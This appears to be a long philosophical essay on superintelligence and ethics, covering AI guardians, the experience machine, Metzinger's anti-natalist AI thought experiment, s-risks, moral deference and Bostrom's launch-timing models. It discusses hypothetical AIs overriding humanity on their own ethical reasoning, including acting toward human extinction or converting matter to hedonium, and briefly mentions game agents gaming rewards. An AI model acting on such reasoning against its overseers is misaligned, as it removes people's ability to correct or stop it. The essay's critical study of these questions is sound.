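Bostrom and Ord answer some objections with a double reversal test. In it, a poison in the water supply threatens to damage everyone's brain slightly, so people have a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, so the same increase in intelligence would have been good even if there had never been any poison.

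A similar case involves war. Suppose a new weapon would double the number of wars, and countries prevent this by giving an AI authority over some of their armed forces. Later the weapon becomes useless, and the number of wars is about to fall to half of what it is today. Nobody should dismantle the AI to bring the wars back. Someone might still want to dismantle it to regain control of the armies, even if that meant more wars. That person doesn't prefer today's number of wars, so the test doesn't show that they are biased. It does show that they value control, and roughly how many wars they would accept to keep it.

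The test is less suited to control than to hardship. We could ask whether humans should make more decisions without machines than they do now, and someone who objects to any change in either direction would have to explain why. But Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Giving machines the final say forever is about as large a change as possible. A person can want machines to make more decisions than they do today without wanting them to make all of them.

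### The experience machine

Perhaps people reject these comfortable worlds because they want more from life than pleasant experiences. The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes in your brain. You will believe it is all really happening. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, and that this shows we care about things besides how our lives feel from the inside. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

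In the 1974 version of the experience machine, people plug in for two years at a time, while in a 1989 version they plug in for life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Dan Weijers asked volunteers about the earlier version, and 9% of those who were against plugging in gave reasons that have no bearing on the value of reality, such as that "getting out every two years would be depressing".

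De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the experiment by supposing that you are already connected to the machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's description, a stranger in a black jacket and sunglasses visits you one Saturday morning and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program. The blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022) reproduces wording in which the machine's operators apologise for connecting the wrong person. You can go back to your real life, or stay connected and have them delete your memory of the conversation.

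De Brigard put this choice to 72 American undergraduates in three groups, who received different information about their real lives.

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine | Chose to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If people cared about reality above all, most of them would have left the machine whatever was waiting outside. If they cared only about the quality of their experiences, nearly all of the third group would have gone to Monaco. De Brigard explains their choices as a preference for the life they already have, which would also explain why Nozick's readers refuse to plug in. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence on these decisions.

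The experiment was small, with about 24 students in each group, so the difference between 46% and 50% is a single person. It is also unclear whether the students who stayed were biased. Although the blog post says the new version removes the worry about abandoning people who depend on you, anyone who leaves the machine still loses every friend and relative they remember. It is not obviously irrational to mind this, even after learning that those people were simulations. In another experiment, about 90% of students who were given either a mug or a chocolate bar refused to exchange it for the other. Bostrom and Ord similarly point out that becoming fond of something you own is not a mistake in reasoning.

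People in a world run by guardians, unlike people in an experience machine, eat real food and have real friends and children. So even if Nozick is right that we want more than pleasant experiences, the guardians' world could provide much of the rest. De Brigard's results suggest that people who had grown up in that world might not want to leave it, just as many of us don't want to enter it. If both groups simply prefer what they know, neither preference is good evidence about which world is better.

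### Caution about changes that we cannot undo

Bostrom and Ord accept that risk can be a good reason to leave things as they are, but they argue that uncertainty alone is not enough, since a change may also turn out much better than expected. They argue that raising human intelligence, though risky, may also reduce other serious threats, since cleverer people might anticipate dangers we do not yet understand. Guardians would also reduce some threats, above all war. But if the guardianship is permanent, people give up the power to reverse it if appointing the guardians proves to be a mistake.

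Suppose, for illustration, that the present is worth 50 and that guardianship is equally likely to go well, which is worth 90, or badly, which is worth 10. If the decision is final, its expected value is 50, no better than the present. If people can go back when guardianship goes badly, a bad result is only a wasted trial, worth perhaps 45, and the expected value rises to 67.5. The highest probability of a bad result worth accepting also rises, from 50% when the decision is final to about 89% when people can reverse it. Someone who refuses the permanent arrangement but accepts the reversible one therefore isn't showing a bias towards the present.

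Waiting allows irreversible harm too, because people die of poverty and war in the meantime, and they are rarely the people deciding whether to wait. Caution therefore supports a trial more than an indefinite delay, if a genuine trial is possible.

A right to return to human government would make guardianship acceptable to many people who now object to it. The arrangement would also no longer meet the definitions of existential catastrophe, which require a permanent loss. But people would have to be able to use the right, and after a century of guardianship perhaps nobody would know how to run a power grid or a court. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have kept governments in check partly because governments needed their work and could not count on soldiers to obey every order. If machines do the work and the policing, a constitutional right alone would give little protection.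 Some humans would have to keep practising the skills of government, with sources of information that the guardians do not control and a physical means of shutting the guardians down.

The rules would also have to set how easily people could use their right to dismiss the guardians. If a bare majority could do so at any time, peace would last only until a majority wanted a war. If dismissal required unanimous agreement, it would never happen. A compromise might require two-thirds of voters in two referendums five years apart, with a vote at least once in each generation so that nobody lived their whole life under an arrangement that only their grandparents had approved. People would still accept some domination between votes, as they do under any government.

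The guardians could also have narrower powers, preventing only mass killing and famine and leaving everything else to humans. Most people already accept a police force with similarly limited powers, and few would object to losing the freedom to start a war. Communities that wanted no guardians could have their own territory, though someone would have to decide what to do if such a community began to mistreat its children.

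None of these safeguards works if the guardians can alter people's minds. Voters who have been made content with everything will vote to keep whatever they have, so the referendum will be worthless. Alteration is therefore acceptable only if each person chooses it, it wears off unless they renew it, and enough people remain unaltered to judge how the others are doing.

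## A superintelligence that reasons better about ethics and disagrees with us

A superintelligence might start from values people gave it and conclude that it would be kinder if humanity did not continue. If it reasons about ethics better than we do, we can't dismiss this conclusion as easily as a paperclip maximiser's, because it may understand our values better than we do.

### Metzinger's thought experiment

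The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), imagines such a system. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The superintelligence knows more than humanity about everything, including ethics, and people accept it as an authority. It is altruistic and respects the values they gave it. *Stipulation.*
2. It discovers that conscious creatures on Earth suffer, and fail to get what they want, far more often than they realise. Hardly any of them has a life that is even neutral on balance. *Factual claim.*
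3. It finds that humans implicitly rank preventing suffering above creating happiness, and it adopts this ranking. *Value premise.*
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing. *Conceptual claim.*
5. Humans cannot accept where this leads because they have an "existence bias", an evolved readiness to do almost anything to go on living. *Factual claim.*
6. Non-existence is therefore in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet, and the AI acts accordingly.

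Metzinger supports the ranking in step 3 by arguing that suffering is more than the opposite of happiness, because it brings an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control. He adds that most people already think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier.

Metzinger doesn't predict this scenario or estimate its probability. He doesn't say exactly what the AI would do. Antinatalists generally want people to stop having children and don't want anyone killed, so a benevolent AI might rely on persuasion. Metzinger expects humans would declare war on it anyway.

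### Objections to the AI's reasoning

Giving priority to suffering does not by itself imply that human life is bad on balance. Suppose a life contains 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If a unit of suffering counts five times as much as a unit of happiness, the life still has a net value of 40 units. Its net value is negative only if suffering counts more than nine times as much, and we can't derive the weight from the ordinary intuition about helping people in pain. That intuition is also about people who already exist. We can agree that a paramedic should treat the injured before entertaining the healthy without wishing that the injured had never existed.

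In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor sees many reasons to think that reducing suffering is more important than creating happiness. But he objects to looking only at experience and ignoring people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. A polar explorer may spend most of a year cold, frightened and bored, and still be right to say the expedition was worth it.

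Metzinger admits that the claim about how much we suffer might be false, or that we might be able to make it false. In what he calls Scenario 2, meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain could make our lives contain more happiness than suffering, perhaps with the AI's help. This would remove the AI's case for human extinction, although he notes that wild animals would still suffer even if all 7.3 billion humans became "vegan Buddhas". Human extinction alone wouldn't help the animals either, and it would remove the only species that might one day try to help them.

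It is also unclear how the AI could know that people are wrong about their own lives. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström notes that many people, himself included, report being mostly happy, but he sees no reason why evolution could not have deluded us about this. That is possible, but an AI that ignored people's reports would need some other measure of suffering, and we can hardly tell which patterns in the brain are painful without asking somebody. The AI might reasonably trust what people say during an experience over what they remember years later. Finding that people forget many of their bad days would support Metzinger's premise, but it would not come close to showing that nearly every life is bad on balance.

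The appeal to existence bias has a different weakness. A desire can have a biological cause without being a mistake. Evolution gave us our horror of pain as well as our wish to live, because animals that ignored their injuries tended to die. If this origin discredits the wish to live, it seems to discredit the urgency of suffering too, and the AI's argument depends on that urgency. Metzinger could reply that we know pain is bad by feeling it, whereas the wish to live is only a craving. But many people would say they also know from experience that being alive is good.

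### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Every Conceivable Harm*, Benatar's case against having children doesn't depend on how much people suffer. He compares two situations, one in which a person, X, exists and one in which X never does. His 2006 book also contains a separate argument from the poor quality of human lives, as Muusavi notes in *How not to reject Benatar's asymmetry argument*, and that one is closer to Metzinger's.

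| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because nobody misses it |

On this argument, never existing is better than existing because it avoids pain. The pleasure in a life gives existing no advantage, because someone who never exists isn't deprived of it. The amounts of pain and pleasure make no difference, so even a long and delightful life with a single headache would harm the person who lived it.

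Benatar thinks that this asymmetry is the best explanation of four things most of us believe:

- We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is odd to have a child for the sake of that child's happiness, but not odd to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
- We can regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers, but we can't regret for a child's sake that we never created a happy one.
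- We are sad about suffering in distant countries, but not about the happy people missing from an uninhabited island.

David Spurrett, in *Hooray for babies*, thinks the asymmetry isn't well enough supported. He points out, for instance, that many religious people and nationalists think we do have a duty to have children. Benatar answers that they believe this for the sake of God or the nation, not the children. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman offers a simpler explanation, that our reasons not to cause suffering are stronger than our reasons to cause good experiences. But that doesn't explain why most of us would rather give an existing person another thirty happy years than create a new person who will have thirty happy years, since the amount of happiness is the same.

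Draper, who raises this problem for Harman in *Benatar and Beyond* (2023), accepts the whole table but denies that Benatar's conclusion follows. On Draper's account, pain is bad unconditionally, whereas a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. Suppose Jane's life would contain 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. By the standards that apply if she exists, her life is worth 80, which is better than nothing. By the standards that apply if she never exists, her pleasure has no value and her life is worth −10. The two sets of standards give opposite results, and Draper sees no reason to privilege either. So for Jane, existing is neither better nor worse than never existing, nor equally good, which means the two can't be compared.

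Benatar would have to count only the badness of pain, the standard that applies in both cases. Draper rejects this because it contradicts the common-sense judgement that someone with a very good life would not have been better off never existing. Metzinger's AI might attribute that judgement to existence bias. But Benatar also relies on common sense for his four supporting beliefs, and it is hard to see why he may trust it for those but reject this judgement.

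Benatar's argument is only about what is good *for the person who would exist*. Even if he is right, someone who takes an impersonal view could agree that Jane is harmed by existing and still think the world is better with her in it. Benatar also denies that his argument commits him to recommending suicide or killing our species, and Draper finds his denial persuasive.

### Futures worse than extinction

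Metzinger and Benatar compare lives much like ours with no lives at all. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Sotala and Gloor consider futures that could be far worse than the present. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than Earth has seen so far. By one published estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of them lived in torment, the victims would outnumber the people alive today by more than a billion to one.

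Sotala and Gloor argue that a civilisation, like a person, can suffer a fate worse than death. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most respondents rated being unable to get out of bed, or depending on a feeding tube, as worse than death. These patients were partly guessing about conditions they had not experienced, but some people who experience such conditions choose euthanasia where it is legal. If we score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly miserable one as −1 and non-existence as 0, a world with 4 billion happy people and 6 billion miserable ones scores −2 billion, which is worse than an empty world.

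Nearly everyone can accept that some futures would be worse than extinction, but people disagree about how much suffering would make a future that bad. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, could accept torment for a minority, or even a period when most lives were miserable, if it led to much more happiness overall. Other views are far less permissive. On one, no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On another, which has roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, happiness is only the absence of suffering, so there is no point in creating happy beings for their own sake.

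Both views have implications that most people would reject. If nothing can make up for torture, then a galaxy of flourishing people is not worth one victim, and our own world has been worse than an empty one since somebody first tortured a prisoner. Sotala and Gloor mention Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a happy city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Many readers admire the citizens who walk away, but we can refuse to benefit from the child's misery without wishing that the city had never existed. If happiness is just the absence of suffering, then a person listening to a favourite piece of music is no happier than someone half asleep who is equally free from discomfort, yet most of us would say that the listener is happier.

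S-risks can greatly lower the break-even risk for someone deciding whether to build AI. If the good outcome is worth 100, the present course 50 and extinction 0, the break-even risk is 50%. If the bad outcome is instead a future of torment worth −400, the possible loss rises from 50 to 450 and the break-even risk falls to 10%. This person might also fear an AI that gets human values slightly wrong more than one that ignores them, if the first would create many unhappy minds and the second would leave none. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for work that reduces extinction risk or s-risk without increasing the other, so that people with different values can support it together. They add that a superintelligence could prevent astronomical suffering as well as cause it.

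### Whether we or the AI should give way

Even if all these arguments fail, a superintelligence could find a better one. Should people then give up values that nearly all of them share, or overrule the AI?

Moral realism gives the best reason to defer to a superintelligence about ethics. If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, then we can all be wrong about them, as we can about physics. In *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom notes that people in sixteenth-century Paris burned cats for entertainment, and that law and custom fully supported slavery in the American South 150 years ago. We are probably making grave moral mistakes too. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Bostrom proposes that we defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its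 beliefs are probably more likely than ours to be true on most topics. He calls this the principle of epistemic deference.

We need a reason to think that a particular AI is better at ethics than we are. We know that a chess program plays better than we do because it beats us, and we can test a physicist's theory by experiment, but ethics has no comparable test. If we check the AI's conclusions against our own values, it will look wrong wherever it disagrees with us, which is where we wanted its help. We could instead check whether it finds errors in our reasoning that we then recognise, and whether it predicts which views people will abandon when they learn more. A good record on such tests would be some evidence in its favour, though a skilled manipulator might pass them too.

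In *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace asks whether moral truth would matter to us if we didn't care about it. One answer in the discussion is that moral reasons override other reasons by definition. But that only defines the word "moral", and someone who wants her children to live may still be unwilling to give them up even if morality requires it.

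Metzinger himself is not a realist. He thinks that sentences about what we ought to do are neither true nor false, and that his AI merely tries to make our moral intuitions consistent. If values depend on human attitudes, the AI can know more than we do about what we care about, but it has no authority beyond that. The aim of consistency also doesn't settle which value to give up. If people care about both preventing suffering and humanity's survival, and these conflict, they could become consistent by caring less about suffering. The AI needs some further reason to sacrifice survival instead.

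Gloor similarly argues that people building such an AI would have to tell it what they mean by "ethics", and that different instructions would give different results. An AI that inferred people's values from their behaviour would never conclude that they are wrong to want to live. One that worked out what wiser versions of them would want might, but there are many ways to imagine someone wiser. He suggests asking whether the AI could eventually persuade us, by argument and without trickery, that it had understood us correctly. If not, we might suspect that its creators had imposed their own view of what we ought to value.

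This gives people a possible veto, but Gloor also sees a danger in using it too readily. A slaveholder who ruled out in advance any conclusion that threatened slavery could never have learned that it was wrong. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which a fixed set of values may lock in an incorrect morality, while values that change freely may drift until we would no longer recognise them as moral.

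People who don't know whether moral realism is true, or which moral theory is correct, have to act under moral uncertainty. One approach is to average the theories' verdicts, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be right. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a theory on which humanity's future is worth 100, and gives 10% to a suffering-focused theory on which it is worth −1,000. The average is −10, so extinction, at 0, ranks higher, even though this person is 90% sure that it would be terrible. If the second theory put the future at −500, the average would be +40 and humanity should continue. It is very unclear how to choose between −1,000 and −500, because the two theories don't measure value on a shared scale.

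A simpler rule is to act on whichever theory you trust most. Clawdemy's *Summary* of a textbook chapter by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks calls this My Favorite Theory. It needs no common scale, but under it a person who is 51% convinced by antinatalism should act as if they were certain.

Uncertainty is more helpful in deciding *when* to act. As with permanent guardians, waiting keeps the choice open, because people could examine the AI's argument for a century and still decide to stop. If the AI is right, the people born in that century will have been harmed, but they would be a tiny fraction of everyone who might ever live. A superintelligence that was uncertain of its conclusions would have the same reason to wait.

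### Bostrom's proposals to make an AI do what is right

If we expect to be wrong about ethics, we may not want to write our present values into an AI. In the alternative, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity, people describe what they are looking for and the AI works out what it is. This could save people from settling many questions themselves. Even hedonism, an unusually simple theory, leaves open whether some pleasures are higher than others, whether pain and pleasure cancel out, and whether two exact copies of a happy brain contain twice as much happiness as one. Bostrom thinks a wrong answer to any of these could be catastrophic.

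In his *moral rightness* proposal, people tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and leave it to discover what that is. This seems to assume moral realism, and Häggström suggests that the AI could shut itself down if it found that there was no objective morality. The larger worry is what happens if there is one. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the only right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die, even though the AI had done exactly what we asked and was right about morality.

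Bostrom's *moral permissibility* proposal is less demanding. The AI first rules out anything morally impermissible, then chooses from the remaining options according to what humans would want on reflection (their coherent extrapolated volition). This helps if more than one action is permissible. Most people think you may keep some of your income even if you could do more good by giving it all away. Similarly, the AI might be permitted to keep us alive even if hedonium would be better. But on the utilitarian theory just described, only the best action is permissible, so the AI would do the same thing under both proposals, and we would die.

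Bostrom would be inclined to make an exception. The AI could turn nearly everything into hedonium but leave us the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, so the exception would reduce the total by only about one hundred-billionth. He accepts that anyone who prefers this option does not put morality above everything else, but he thinks they can still give it great weight.

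Häggström disagrees, although he shares the preference. He thinks we should consider only the Milky Way, because what happens in the other galaxies is the same either way. There we might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which he thinks would be worse than every other immoral act in history combined. Excusing this because the loss is a small fraction of the universe would be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. A participant in Grace's reading group replied that we can't be sure the AI is right about morality. He also thought people would be more likely to build such an AI correctly if their descendants let them use some of the galaxy's resources for their own development.

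Häggström's objection is strong if utilitarianism is certainly true. But we would be choosing before we knew that, and setting aside a galaxy for humans seems a modest sacrifice to protect against a mistaken theory. The compromise works much less well with Metzinger's AI, which aims to minimize suffering. An AI that aims for as much pleasure as possible would miss only a small opportunity by leaving us a galaxy, whereas for Metzinger's AI that galaxy might contain nearly all the suffering left in the universe.

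### Whether intelligence would make an AI moral

Bostrom's proposals assume that people have to give an AI the goal of acting morally. Some people think a superintelligence would acquire that goal by itself. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung examines two arguments for this view and rejects both.

One argument starts from the idea that smarter people reason better, presumably about morality too. In summarising his paper, Dung borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters morally and what matters in general may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, an AI that became superintelligent would probably learn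 ethics in the process.

Dung replies that knowing what is right is different from caring about it. A paperclip maximiser might write excellent papers on ethics, but if its only goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to change that goal, since a change would usually mean fewer paperclips. One objection is that humans sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them. Dung answers that our most basic goals, such as eating and breathing, may not change in this way. This is only partly convincing, because a hunger striker can decide that something matters more than food. Dung argues more convincingly that developers, who train many AI systems by rewarding them, can train a system to be very good at obtaining almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because this earned them points. Dung admits that nobody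 knows whether a system able to handle a wide range of real tasks could still be trained to pursue almost any reward.

The other argument, which Häggström set out in 2018, needs three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths. *Moral realism.*
2. It is possible to know them, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. *Moral internalism.*

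In a 2020 survey, about 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

The argument also needs a strong form of internalism. Many internalists think that moral judgements motivate only people who are practically rational or psychologically normal, and an AI might be neither. Others think that a stronger motive can override a moral one. According to Dung, even the strong form doesn't help, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a professor of ethics gave flawless moral advice but never felt any urge to follow it, a strong internalist would say that the professor wasn't making genuine moral judgements. Likewise, if an AI said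 that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, the internalist would conclude that it didn't really mean "wrong", but that conclusion wouldn't have prevented the deaths.

Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), offers a more practical reason for optimism, similar to Barnett's point about training on human writing. He thinks language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that they need those values to tell which of countless possibilities are relevant. He concludes that intelligence and values are not separate in these systems. But Dung's distinction between knowing and caring still applies, and after language models learn from text, developers also train them with rewards. Human writing also contains the arguments of Benatar and Metzinger, so a model that did absorb our values might still follow some of them to conclusions that most of us reject.

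If all these difficulties disappeared, a superintelligence would know what was right and do it. That would rule out the paperclip maximiser, assuming its conduct is wrong, but not extinction, since the hedonium builder would be acting rightly if hedonistic utilitarianism were true. Dung accepts in a footnote that if humanity's extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. So anyone who expects to be safe because a superintelligence will be moral must also assume that the true morality is one under which we survive.

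## Bostrom's calculation of when superintelligence is worth its risk to people now alive

An attempt to build superintelligence might kill everyone. But everyone now alive will die anyway unless someone finds a way to prevent death, and a superintelligence might find a way. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk these people should accept and how long they should wait for the risk to fall.

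Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and he can expect to live only a few months. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. The disease stands for ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day. Some writers on AI compare launching a superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because refusing to build it would not keep people safe the way refusing to play roulette does.

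Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, counting only people who already exist. This surprised many readers, because he is best known for arguing that extinction is so bad because an enormous number of people could live in the future. He leaves an impersonal analysis for later, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Launching now or never

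Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

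Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This is the break-even risk if the average person would live another 1,400 years after a good outcome, 40 years on the present course and none after a bad outcome. Even at a 90% risk of extinction, launching superintelligence raises the average person's expected remaining life from 40 years to 140.

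The limit changes if ageing remains incurable, or if life after the launch is better as well as longer.

| Remaining life expectancy after a successful launch | Life no better than now | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

So the 97% limit depends on a medical forecast and on treating death as the worst possible result. If a failed launch could trap people in lives as bad as the successful ones are good, the bad outcome would be worth −1,400 and the limit would fall to 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher probability of misalignment than of extinction.

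### Waiting for a safer launch

Patients sometimes postpone an operation until a more skilful surgeon is available. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but they keep dying in the meantime. He sets the death rate before launch at m₀ = 1/40 a year and the rate after a successful launch at m₁ = 1/1,400. If p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which it falls, a person who waits t years can expect to live

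E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The part before the plus sign counts the years before the launch. The rest multiplies the chance of still being alive by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and each year is 10% lower than the year before, which makes r about 0.105. The formula then gives 9.4 years, matching the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Calculating E(t) for other dates shows how much the choice of date matters.

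| Launch | Chance of living to see it | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 |
| After 20 years | 61% | 6% | 813 |
| After 30 years | 47% | 2% | 668 |
| Never | – | – | 40 |

At 9.4 years, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about two people in a hundred would miss a successful launch that they would otherwise have lived to see. Waiting longer therefore gains nothing, so the best time to launch in the model is when the chance that everyone will die is still nearly one in five.

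Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it steadily but fairly slowly. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting achieves so little. The delay rises to 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but is only 1.7 years at 90%, because researchers then finish most of the work quickly.

### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

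Bostrom then adds three complications, keeping each one as he adds the next. The table gives the best delay when safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| What the model includes | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
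| Life after launch also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years also worth less to those who have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18. By Bostrom's formulas, this lowers the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore holds only if people care as much about a year of life a thousand years from now as about next year.

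If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises again, to 72%. A better life makes people willing to launch sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, someone in the 3% model would still wait whenever the risk was above 34%, because the chance of reaching it would grow faster through research than its value would shrink through death and discounting. If the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting also starts to favour an earlier launch, because it reduces the value of a better life that comes later.

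The last row assumes that ten more years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He represents this with a standard curve from health economics, in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. With discounting and better lives also included, the limit for an immediate launch is about 61%.

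This curve still implies quite a high tolerance for risk. Without discounting, a person with 40 years to live should accept a coin toss between immediate death and 102 more years, because 102 is about 2.55 times 40 and 2.55 to the power 0.74 is 2. Many people would surely refuse, and they should want a longer delay than the last row gives, at least where the initial risk is high.

### The old, the sick and the poor

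The best date also differs from person to person. If the initial risk is again 50% and falls by 10% a year, the simple timing formula implies that someone with six years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 65 years left should want to wait about 13 years. A child should probably want to wait even longer than the formula implies, because it assumes a constant risk of death and children in safe places seldom die. People in pain or poverty also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

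Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this weighting favours an earlier launch, because many of the worst off are ill or near death. Poor countries have younger populations, but he points out that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The argument depends on who counts as worst off. If it is people with few years left, the old get priority, but if it is people who have lived few years, priority goes to the young, who can wait. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim merely because he has lived fewer years so far.

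Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70, after which more years add little. On this view, the young could lose a great deal from a failed launch while the old could gain little from a successful one, so the best launch date would be much later. He replies that extra years seem unattractive at 85 largely because of illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence might cure. Even now, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

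### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, someone could launch a superintelligence today. Bostrom's fuller model separates the time until the system is ready from a deliberate pause before its release. Until the system exists, safety researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it does, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects safety progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months of the pause and fast for about a year, with diminishing returns after that.

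Suppose the finished system has a 30% risk of killing everyone. If safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for four months and then 25% a year for a year, the risk falls to about 15%. If the rate then drops to 5% a year, another year's work lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. At the model's death rate, waiting that year also lowers a person's chance of surviving until launch by about two points, so it is better to launch. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

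His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly and then be ready to slow down before using it fully. In some scenarios, hurrying through the early stage is worthwhile because it brings forward the period of rapid safety progress. In one, the system would be ready after five years by default, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

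A pause also allows testing. Bostrom imagines researchers who think the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. They run a test in which a system's chance of failing equals its risk. A single pass would lower their estimate to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems rarely pass. A launch policy that responds to the results is then better than a date fixed in advance. Such a policy helps only if whoever is in charge would delay the launch after a failure.

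Bostrom's support for a pause depends on when and how it happens. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. A government ban might exempt the military, a worldwide ban might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement, and development might move to less careful countries. He finds it more attractive for a company ahead of its rivals to use its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends when the others catch up. He adds that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

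### The same forecasts when future people count

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view, on which even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. This is because humanity's future could be so long. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose one billionth of that future, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it on average. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of up to ten million years.

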